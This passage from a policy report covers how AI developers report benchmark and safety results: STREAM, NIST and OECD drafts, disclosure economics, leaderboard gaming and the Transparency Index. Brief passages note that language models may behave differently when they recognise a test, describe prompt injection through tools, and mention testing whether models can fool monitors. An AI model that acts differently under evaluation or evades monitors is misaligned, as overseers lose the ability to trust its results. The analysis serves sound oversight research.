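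Under STREAM, a developer states what danger a test is meant to detect and what result would rule the danger in or out. It gives a sample question, the number of questions and the scoring method, and identifies the exact model version and which safeguards were on. It also reports how uncertain the result is, how human experts did on the same test, and what evidence would overturn its conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, an independent body can see it and confirm this in the system card.

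The template covers only the quality of the report. A developer could follow it perfectly and still describe a poor test, though readers would be more likely to notice the test's flaws.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards for being among the most detailed available. At least one card fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in their summary, and none met the other seven. No card included a sample question or a full account of how the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities.

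OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59 per cent on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers later ran a harder version in which the model must find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44 per cent to o1's 35. The easier version had hidden this improvement from readers of OpenAI's report. The makers published their recommended version only after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI was not ignoring official instructions.

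The Gemini card had a different gap, in that Google DeepMind compared the model with its own earlier models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini did better than the experts on three of the six tests and might have matched them on the other three. Comparing the model with experts is more useful for judging its danger than knowing that it beat the previous Gemini.

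STREAM clearly came from disclosure, since the gaps in reporting were visible only because developers had published system cards. It is less clear how many developers now use it. The comparison of three system cards with the STREAM template doesn't measure adoption, because the cards came out before the template. All three people who made the comparison had also helped to write STREAM, but they sent their assessments to the companies for correction before publishing.

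Delaney's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a single standard for reporting the risks of models that companies use internally before release. The standard is designed to work under the California, New York and EU rules, so developers would not have to write three different reports.

### A common format for incidents

The OECD has also proposed a common format for incident reports. Its 2025 framework lists 29 pieces of information, seven of them mandatory. They include what happened, when and where, who suffered harm, how severe it was and what the AI system was for.

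The OECD drew the list partly from the AI Incident Database, its own incident monitor and its international portal for product recalls. This is good evidence that collecting reports can lead to a reporting standard. But the format is voluntary, and a government that adopts it still has to decide which incidents people must report. If California used it with SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, its reports would be more consistent but would still leave out the Hugging Face breach.

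### NIST's drafts

By 2024 many governments wanted developers to document their models, but few had said what the documents should contain. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, compared eight policy frameworks in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*. It found little detail on the form or content of the documents the frameworks called for, including incident reports.

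NIST is preparing a "zero draft" of a standard for documenting AI models and data, a preliminary text that it will hand to a standards committee. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) attributes the effort to the many inconsistent templates that researchers and companies had already produced. The draft therefore grew out of both the practice of publishing model cards and requests for a common format, most notably from industry.

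*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, July 2026) sets out the first full draft. Its core template for a model has eight fields, including intended use, training, evaluation and maintenance. Only the field that identifies the model is compulsory, so a developer could follow the template without publishing any test results.

The draft also has a more detailed default version, which recommends giving evaluation methods and results, plus incident reports if the model was already in use. A group can write its own version, called a profile, with stricter rules for a field such as medicine. Companies that met NIST at a session hosted by Partnership on AI liked this arrangement because finance and healthcare need different details, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026). They also wanted plain-language examples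 and trials outside the technology sector.

NIST left documentation of whole AI systems out of the draft, saying practice there was too immature to standardise. For a chatbot, the draft would cover the trained model but not the filters and software around it. The study of 150 failures in compound systems, discussed earlier, showed that many failures happen in those parts. Developers would need to publish more about their complete systems before NIST had much practice to standardise.

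NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks, published in January 2026, draws on a different kind of disclosure. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models in partnership with leading US developers, and this experience shaped the guidance, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guidance covers how to choose and run a benchmark and how to analyse and report the results.

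Kolt and colleagues predicted something close to this, that officials would learn from access to developers' models and write better instructions for everyone. But outsiders can't trace a recommendation to a particular failure or result, because much of the testing is private. The guidance has at least reached other governments. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI testing bodies, refers readers to it for advice on testing AI agents.

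NIST has also published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which describes four stages an organisation can follow to design a test around its own goals. A hospital could use it to test whether an AI system helps its staff, but the results might not be comparable with those of another hospital that designed a different test.

All of these documents are voluntary, and it is hard to tell how much effect they will have. A report for NIST by Julia Lane found that people often develop AI standards without a formal way to measure whether anyone adopts them or whether they work, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*.

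### International and European standards

ISO and IEC develop AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. In 2023 they published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for organisations that build or use AI. ISO/IEC 12792, from 2025, sets out the types of information people may need about an AI system, so that developers and customers can use the same terms. Neither standard sets a threshold for acceptable model behaviour.

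NIST's documentation draft is still several steps from becoming a standard. NIST took comments until September 16, 2026 and plans a revision that may be the final one. It will then submit the text to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If both committees accept the project, their members can rewrite the text, and NIST will have no more say than any other participant.

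European harmonised standards could have more force because of the presumption of compliance described earlier. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten topics for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping, transparency and accuracy. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025, and the set was still incomplete in late 2026.

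Part of the delay arose because the committees started work before the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. They also could not simply copy ISO/IEC standards. The Commission's Joint Research Centre pointed out that existing international standards mostly treat risk as a threat to an organisation's own goals, whereas the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. Experts from many countries need time to agree on measurable requirements for those rights.

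In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to finish the standards by the end of 2026. Small groups would complete the most overdue drafts, and a draft that passed its public consultation could skip the final vote. The Commission cited the missing standards as a reason to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, and the EU then postponed them.

Providers of high-risk systems will not have to report serious incidents under the Act until December 2027 at the earliest, and the committees writing these standards are supposed to finish long before then. Their members can use published incidents, research and their own experience, but the reports required by the Act could influence only later editions.

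The table compares how closely each result is linked to disclosure.

| Result | Main source | Link to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's demographic tests of face recognition | Outsiders' audits, NIST's own earlier work | Strong, but vendors did not disclose first |
| AIR-Bench | Company policies and government rules | Direct, but the policies do not record failures |
| *RealHarm* | Public reports of chatbot failures | Direct |
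| *AILuminate* | Hazards chosen by a consortium | Weak |
| Hiroshima framework 2.0 | Feedback from the first reports and a pilot | Direct, but only the report format changed |
| STREAM | Gaps in system cards | Direct |
| OECD incident format | Collections of incidents and recalls | Direct |
| NIST's benchmark guidance | Testing in partnership with developers | Plausible, but mostly private |
| European AI standards | The AI Act and committee negotiation | Little visible so far |

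### Who gets to write the standards?

Critics say the committees are open mainly to large companies. Members need technical knowledge and time for years of meetings, and a company can pay staff to attend. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the 143 members of the European AI standards committee worked for companies or consultancies. If the members with the most influence sell AI systems, they have an interest in requirements that their products already meet.

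Defenders reply that the people who build AI systems know which tests are practical, and that a standard offers no protection if nobody can follow it. EU rules also give consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses a role in standards work, and the public can comment on drafts. NIST began its zero drafts partly to broaden participation, and anyone could email comments without joining a committee.

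These measures help, but a group that can comment may still lack the staff to defend a proposal through several rounds of drafting. Partnership on AI therefore recommends that governments, industry and standards bodies help civil society groups and academics take part. NIST's process has the same weakness at its later stages, because companies could remove or soften a requirement in committee after the public has commented on it.

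Better public evidence would also reduce the advantage of large companies. A consumer group that wants a test for a particular failure must now rely on news stories or on what company experts choose to share. With access to several hundred categorized incidents, it could show that the failure happens at many companies and argue for the test without having its own engineers. FAA staff used similar evidence about cockpit distractions to justify the sterile cockpit rule.

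## Why do developers withhold bad results or aim at the reported number?

Standards committees can learn only from published results, and developers have an obvious reason to withhold poor ones. Two economists argued in 1981 that staying silent should not protect a firm for long, because customers will suspect the worst. But their argument rests on assumptions that often fail for AI. Developers that do publish can also raise a reported score without improving what it is supposed to measure.

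### Why silence should unravel

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples each. Customers know that the seller has counted the apples. If the label promises at least six, they can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, they can conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) likewise concludes that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

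The same reasoning applies to a whole industry. Suppose AI developers have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and only those above 0.9 publish. The silent developers then average 0.45, so one with a score of 0.6 looks better if it publishes. Once everyone above 0.45 has published, the average among the silent developers drops to about 0.23, and more of them have a reason to publish. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing.

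It requires that firms can't lie because buyers can check their claims at no cost, that publishing is free, that buyers know the firm has the information, and that buyers think carefully about what silence means. If all this held for AI, a law requiring disclosure would add little to a law against lying.

### When publishing has a cost

Publishing a result can cost a developer money, because the developer may have to verify it first or may reveal something useful to rivals. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* shows how such a cost stops the unravelling.

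Suppose again that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that publishing lowers a firm's payoff by c, in the same units. A firm of quality x that publishes gets x − c. If all firms below some threshold T stay silent, their average quality is T/2, and readers value each of them at that average. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

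If publishing costs 0.1, the lowest-quality fifth of firms stay silent. A firm of quality 0.15 would net only 0.05 by publishing, but readers value it at 0.1 if it stays silent. If the cost reaches 0.5, no firm publishes.

This calculation assumes that every firm loses the same amount, but the most advanced developer may lose more than the others by warning about a dangerous AI model. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. The warning helped defenders, but rivals also learned from it what Anthropic could build. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation of the model "fear-based marketing".

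*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models how the risk of speeding up rivals can discourage laboratories from issuing safety warnings. Suppose a warning is worth 10 to the laboratory that issues it, and the cost of preparing one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 25. Rivals speed up their research after half of all warnings. A laboratory with a large lead loses 12 when this happens, so it expects to lose 6 per warning. It therefore warns only if preparation costs less than 4, which happens 16 per cent of the time. A laboratory with a small lead loses 4 when rivals speed up, so it expects to lose only 2 per warning. It warns if preparation costs less than 8, which happens 32 per cent of the time.

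A government could pay laboratories to issue warnings, but a laboratory's rival would then be more likely to speed up after each one. If a payment raises the value of a warning from 10 to 12, both laboratories warn a fifth more often, but the rival speeds up after 60 per cent of warnings instead of 50. A confidential channel alongside public warnings can reduce this reaction. Ding offers a theory, not evidence that any laboratory has hidden a danger, and notes that one can't tell from public records whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's plans.

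### When readers can't tell who ran the test

Silence is also safer for a firm when outsiders think it might have nothing to report. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) studied managers who may or may not have private information. For an AI developer, that information could be the result of a voluntary safety test.

Suppose each firm has a result with probability p, and publishing is free. The silent firms are a mixture. A share 1 − p of all firms have no result, and their average quality is 1/2. Another share, pT, have results below the threshold T, and their average is T/2. The average quality of all silent firms is therefore:

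[(1 − p)/2 + pT²/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pT]

A firm at the threshold is indifferent, so this average must equal T. Multiplying out gives pT² + 2(1 − p)T − (1 − p) = 0. If s is the square root of 1 − p, the positive solution is T = (s − s²)/(1 − s²), which simplifies to s/(1 + s).

If half of firms have results, the threshold for publishing is 0.41. Out of 100 firms, 50 have nothing to publish and about 21 others withhold a poor result, and readers cannot tell the two groups apart. If 90 per cent have results, the threshold falls to 0.24. Even at 99 per cent it is 0.09, so about one in 11 firms with a result still withholds it. This also harms firms that never ran the test, because readers assume they are worse than average.

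A law could reduce this silence without forcing developers to publish every score, by requiring them to list every test they ran. Readers who saw a test listed without a score would then know that a result existed. In the formula, p would become 1 and the threshold would fall to zero. Publishing would still have a cost, so firms with scores below 2c could stay silent, but they could no longer pass for firms that had not run the test. The list would have to be complete and specific, since an entry such as "biology tests" could hide ten runs with different results.

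Companies have announced that their AI models solved several famous mathematics problems, but not how many problems the models tried and failed to solve. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They built a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems, gave each model the same budget and reported the results for all 68.

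Firms disclose more bad news than these calculations imply. Smith points out that company managers often disclose it, perhaps to build a reputation for honesty or avoid lawsuits. AI developers have also done so. Anthropic, for example, published its review of Claude's unintended actions. The calculations are more useful for identifying which rules would reduce silence than for predicting how many developers will stay silent.

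### The penalty for looking

A duty to publish bad results can discourage firms from looking for them. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) found that firms in its model learn less about their products' risks when disclosure is mandatory, because they can no longer withhold an unfavourable result.

A firm can have more reason to run a safety test when it is allowed to withhold a bad result. Suppose a test costs a firm 2 and is equally likely to raise or lower the value of its product by 10. If the firm must publish the result, the gains and losses cancel out on average, so it saves money by not testing. Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and two-thirds of firms have tested. Half of those have bad results and stay silent, so they make up half of all silent firms, and readers mark every silent firm down by 5. A firm that tests has an even chance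 of gaining 10 or losing 5, for an average gain of 2.5, while a firm that doesn't test loses 5 for certain. Testing therefore leaves a firm 7.5 better off on average, before subtracting the test's cost of 2.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, depending on how much testing compulsory disclosure deters. Their theoretical model does not measure this effect in any industry. They add that the problem would disappear if a government could perfectly regulate how much firms test, but real rules leave gaps. US bicycle makers, for example, must test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not a heavier one.

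The duty to list tests has the same weakness, since a developer can shorten its list by running fewer tests. Also requiring a minimum set would limit this, but the American state laws on frontier AI do not prescribe any tests.

Developers that report failures also have a reason not to search for them thoroughly. A developer that searches its logs twice as hard will usually find more failures, so its system can look worse than a rival's that fails more often, as with the two insurance-claims agents compared earlier. By contrast, on a benchmark with a fixed set of questions, marking the answers more carefully does not usually lower the score.

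Developers can withhold failure reports without arousing suspicion because a firm with few reports looks safe, whereas a missing test score looks suspicious. Legal protection like that given to people who report mistakes in aviation can spare developers a fine, but it can't stop customers or journalists from ranking them by the number of failures they report. Regulators could reduce this disadvantage by publishing how hard each developer searched for failures alongside what it found.

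### When a measure becomes a target

Once a number affects sales or regulation, firms have a reason to improve it in the easiest way available. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it to control something, an idea popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A developer can raise its model's score on a medical exam by teaching the model more medicine or by training it on the exam questions. Some surgeons took a similar shortcut by turning away very ill patients to protect their published death rates.

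Another shortcut is to choose the best of several scores. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site calculates each model's score from its wins and losses, adjusted for the strength of its opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the version they chose to release. Meta privately tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

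Luck affects any score based on a limited number of votes, so the highest of many scores is probably too high. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If errors were independent, the best of 27 identical copies with that margin would score about 20 points too high on average.

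Arena replied that the two margins overlapped, so the scores were not meaningfully different. This is true, but a developer that can choose between them will still publish the higher one. Arena's stronger argument is that the effect is small. It calculates that a developer would gain about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would fade as people voted on the released model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates larger gains, but its figures are inconsistent. It reports about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another. Private testing can also help a developer find a version that really is better.

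Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own rankings. Singh and colleagues also say testing was unfair because only a few favoured developers knew they could test many versions. Arena says the option was open to all and that it had published its policy in March 2024.

Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), which sets out the rules as of April 30, 2026, still allows developers to test several versions and receive the results privately. If a developer then releases one, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. This deals with lucky scores, but readers still can't see the full list of attempts.

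### Training on the test

A model can also do well on a test because its training data included the questions or very similar ones. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show what would happen on the public leaderboard. It still shows how much a developer can gain by training for a particular style of question.

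Tests built from recorded failures are especially vulnerable to contamination from training data, because the records are often public. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI reports in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* that the new model scored 100 per cent and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5 per cent. OpenAI was concerned that the models might have learned about old flaws in training, so it built another version from flaws dating from June to August 2026. On that version, Astra's score fell to 39.0 per cent and Sol's to 5.5 per cent.

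The newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so training may not explain the whole fall. But the original test poorly predicted how the models would handle new flaws. The older model did almost four-fifths as well as the newer one on that test, but only about a seventh as well on recent flaws.

Access to a benchmark's questions does not always help a developer. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, while Epoch kept the other 20 hidden. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved three of the 28 visible problems and five of the 20 hidden ones. The numbers are small, but the model showed no sign of an advantage on the problems OpenAI could see.

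### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected a compulsory emissions test. The software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

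The cars had passed a detailed, legally binding technical standard. The fixed procedure made results comparable but also made the test easy to recognise. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the high emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

AI models, too, increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but a language model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, so its developer could publish a misleading score in good faith. As with the cars, evidence from ordinary use is a check on test results, which is a reason to collect failure reports even for systems with excellent scores.

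### How quickly a benchmark wears out

An honest score also becomes less useful once nearly every system does well. When Epoch launched FrontierMath's hardest tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

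The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven in June 2026. That left 41 problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of them. The changes are far too small to explain the rise.

Suppose a legislature had decided in July 2025 that any model scoring above 50 per cent on this tier must undergo an outside safety review. No model would have needed a review at the time. Fourteen months later, all five models that OpenAI compared on this tier would have needed one, with scores from 73.2 to 97.6 per cent. The rule would have stopped singling out the most capable models before many legislatures could have amended it. A model better than GPT-6 Astra could outscore it by at most one problem on this tier.

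A saturated test can still be useful as a minimum requirement. A crash test that every new car passes serves its purpose, which is to keep unsafe cars off the road. But thresholds meant to identify unusually powerful AI models require tests that most models still fail.

A harder test may also fail to distinguish between systems. On the 68 unsolved problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*, GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent and the other four models scored zero, so a regulator could not have used the results to rank those four.

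### Remedies and what they cost

Test makers can keep their questions secret so that developers can't train on them, but secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Most FrontierMath problems are unpublished, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Across all tiers, Epoch then corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Mathematicians might have caught many of the errors sooner if the problems had been public. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers may be able to record the questions it receives.

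Replacing questions regularly limits the damage from leaks and keeps a test difficult. But someone has to pay for new questions, and scores from different years can't be compared unless testers also run some older models on the new version. A law that names a fixed set of questions would make replacing them harder. Legislators could instead give a body the power to update the test, but that body would need protection from pressure by the companies it tests.

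Outside testers can test every developer's models under the same conditions. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports the model's score on ARC-AGI-3 when run with the benchmark's standard software. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9 per cent and said in a footnote that it had used its own software and changed two settings to match real use more closely. Both figures may be accurate, but a buyer comparing models from different companies needs results from the same setup.

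Such testing takes money and access. Running *FrontierMath Erdős* can cost up to $20,400 per model at the $300 allowed for each problem, and testing a model's behaviour inside a company also requires the company's cooperation. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), developers may be more willing to admit assessors who publish nothing, but then outsiders can't judge the findings or press the developer to act on them. As a compromise, assessors can give the developer a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions, while keeping control of the report's contents.

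## How complete are developers' own reports?

Most developers report what their models can do, but few say how much people use them, whether the test questions were in the training data, or what has gone wrong. The most detailed evidence on these gaps comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other US universities have published three times since October 2023.

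### Scoring companies on 100 questions

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. A company earned one point for each specific piece of information it had made public about its main model or its own practices. The points don't show whether that information is accurate. Thirty-four questions cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself and its tests; and 36 cover its use after release.

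Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 89 per cent of the scores. They settled the rest by discussion and sent the results to the companies, which could correct them or publish more information. The companies' responses raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025, which the paper truncates to 40. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

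Much of the 17-point fall in the average score came from scoring different companies. Five companies from the 2024 edition were missing in 2025, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5. The eight companies in the table below appeared in both years, and their average fell by about six points.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
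| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Average | 53 | 47 |

Even this smaller fall reflects both harder questions and less disclosure. Of the 100 questions in 2025, only nine were unchanged, while 36 were reworked and 55 were new. In 2024 a company could earn a point by describing its model's abilities in general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A few questions became easier. For example, companies had to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, rather than all of them.

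Scores also depend on who fills in the answers. Seven companies wrote their own reports in 2025 and averaged 54. Wan and colleagues had to search public documents for the other six, which averaged 25. Anthropic and Mistral had written their own reports in 2024 but did not in 2025, which may partly explain why their scores fell. Mistral had also switched its main model from one anyone could download to one it kept on its own servers. The researchers also missed public information on about 13 questions per company, which an AI agent found by searching the same sources.

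Some companies became more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had previously given as 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Meta had disclosed the type and number of chips it used to train an earlier model, but for Llama 4 it gave the type and the total hours of computing, without the number of chips.

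The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports for the index fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy.

The December 2025 edition was still the latest a year later, so the index does not yet show whether the new laws have made a difference. California's law took effect after the scoring ended. The EU's requirement that developers publish a summary of their training data had only just begun, and Wan and colleagues expect it to raise scores in the next edition.

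Other researchers have started to reuse the questions. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applies 24 of them to 41 model releases to track what developers disclose about the first stage of training from one model to the next. A different list of questions can give a much better impression of developers. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about the documents that the EU's AI Act calls for. The models averaged 64 per cent of the available points, and the lowest score was 43 per cent.

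### The least disclosed facts

Companies disclosed least about their training data. They earned an average of 15 per cent of the points on the five questions about its size, languages, subjects and availability to outsiders, and eight of the 13 companies earned none. They earned 25 per cent on how people use their models, 26 per cent on computing power and 29 per cent on the models' effects after release. They earned 69 per cent on their rules for users, which they need to publish anyway to enforce them.

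Two of the gaps matter especially for benchmarks and failure rates. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, and none gave detailed usage figures for its main model.

Developers are also more likely to report their models' capabilities than their risks. Twelve of the 13 developers published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Outsiders could rerun the capability tests of two companies, AI21 Labs and IBM, but only IBM's risk tests.

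A long system card can still leave gaps. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic released a long system card with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026 but did not disclose the models' size, design, training data or training methods.

The total score is a poor guide to what a developer says about safety, because every question counts equally. Publishing a training run's water use earns the same point as publishing a risk test. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72 overall but earned 40 per cent on both risks and safeguards within the model. OpenAI scored 35 overall but earned 60 per cent on risks and 80 per cent on safeguards. A committee writing a safety standard would learn more from OpenAI's reports than the ranking suggests.

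### Why large developers score in the middle

Wan and colleagues scored Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which are all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported safety organisation. All five scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a very high one. They found no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

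This is a guess about motives, and it does not fit Meta well. Meta's score halved in a year, and a company worried about its ranking would probably not have let that happen.

The type of customer may explain more of the difference in scores. The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to other businesses, which may want to know about training data and safeguards before they build a product on someone else's model. Someone choosing a chatbot for personal use is unlikely to ask. But Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored 39, so having business customers does not guarantee a high score. IBM's example shows that a company can answer nearly every question if it chooses to.

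### Test results that readers cannot compare

Developers report results on a common set of benchmarks for ability but not for safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* checked which results developers had reported for seven leading models from 2025. They had reported 36 of 63 possible results on nine well-known benchmarks of general ability, but five of 63 on nine benchmarks of safety and responsible use. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5, one was for GPT-5.2 and one was for Mistral 3 Large, and the other four models had none.

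Stanford HAI notes that the companies do run their own safety tests but rarely report results on a common set of benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks also affects the count, since one of the nine dates from 2021 and a developer may have good reasons to prefer a newer test. Still, seven companies' private tests give a buyer little help in judging which model is safer.

Even when two developers report on the same danger, their results may not be comparable. Two system cards from September 2026 illustrate this for cyberattacks. Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* two days later.

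Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra protections that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Testing Mythos therefore gives a closer measure of what the model can do than testing Fable, which shows what an ordinary user can get it to do.

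OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating therefore describes Astra's ability when well equipped, and OpenAI strengthened its protections before release. Setting that rating beside a result for Fable would compare Astra's full ability with Fable's behaviour with safeguards on. Mythos would be a fairer comparison, but only if the testers had used similar tools and turned off similar safeguards.

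The reported success rate can depend just as much on how many attempts the developer allows. Suppose a model breaks into a test system on 20 per cent of its tries. A developer that allows one try will report 20 per cent, while one that allows ten and counts any success will report about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>), provided that the tries are independent. Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on whether a real attacker could keep trying.

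Results for a single model can also change with the setting. In a prompt injection, an attacker gives a model instructions that its developer or user would not want it to follow. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through chat, but failed more often when it came through tools or outside content. A company that published only the chat result would mislead anyone who planned to use the model as an agent, even though the result was accurate. OpenAI added a similar caution to the alignment section of Astra's card six days after release, saying that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

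The STREAM template described earlier makes developers state such conditions for chemical and biological tests, but it does not cover cyberattacks.

### Models at work inside the company

Developers use their strongest models internally, sometimes long before the public can, to write code, run experiments and produce training data for later models. A fault in such a model could affect its successors. The state laws and the EU's Code require some reporting on internal use, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither California's law nor the Code specifies which facts developers should report.

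One proposal lists questions for developers in four areas: what their models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards are in place, and who is in charge. A developer would state whether its models usually work without human guidance for seconds, minutes, hours or days. It would give the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews, and say whether it had tried to make the model fool its monitors. It would also report scores on a few public benchmarks after every major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

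Some of these answers would be easy to compare. If one developer's experts reviewed 90 per cent of changes and another's reviewed 10 per cent, a regulator could ask why. The benchmark scores may be less useful because, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, the strongest models may be close to the maximum on the suggested tests.

The list covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, even if customers can use it too. A rule limited to unreleased models would drop a model on the day it went on sale, even though staff might still be using it to train the next one, and with fewer restrictions than customers have.

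Developers have reasons to keep some of the answers private. If rivals saw a developer suddenly shift computing power to internal research, they might infer that a breakthrough was near and hurry their own work. Charnock and colleagues would therefore let developers publish summaries and give the details to regulators or outside examiners under confidentiality agreements. They admit that negative findings could still harm a company's reputation, though examinations are partly meant to expose problems. In one exercise they cite, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

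### What companies tell investors

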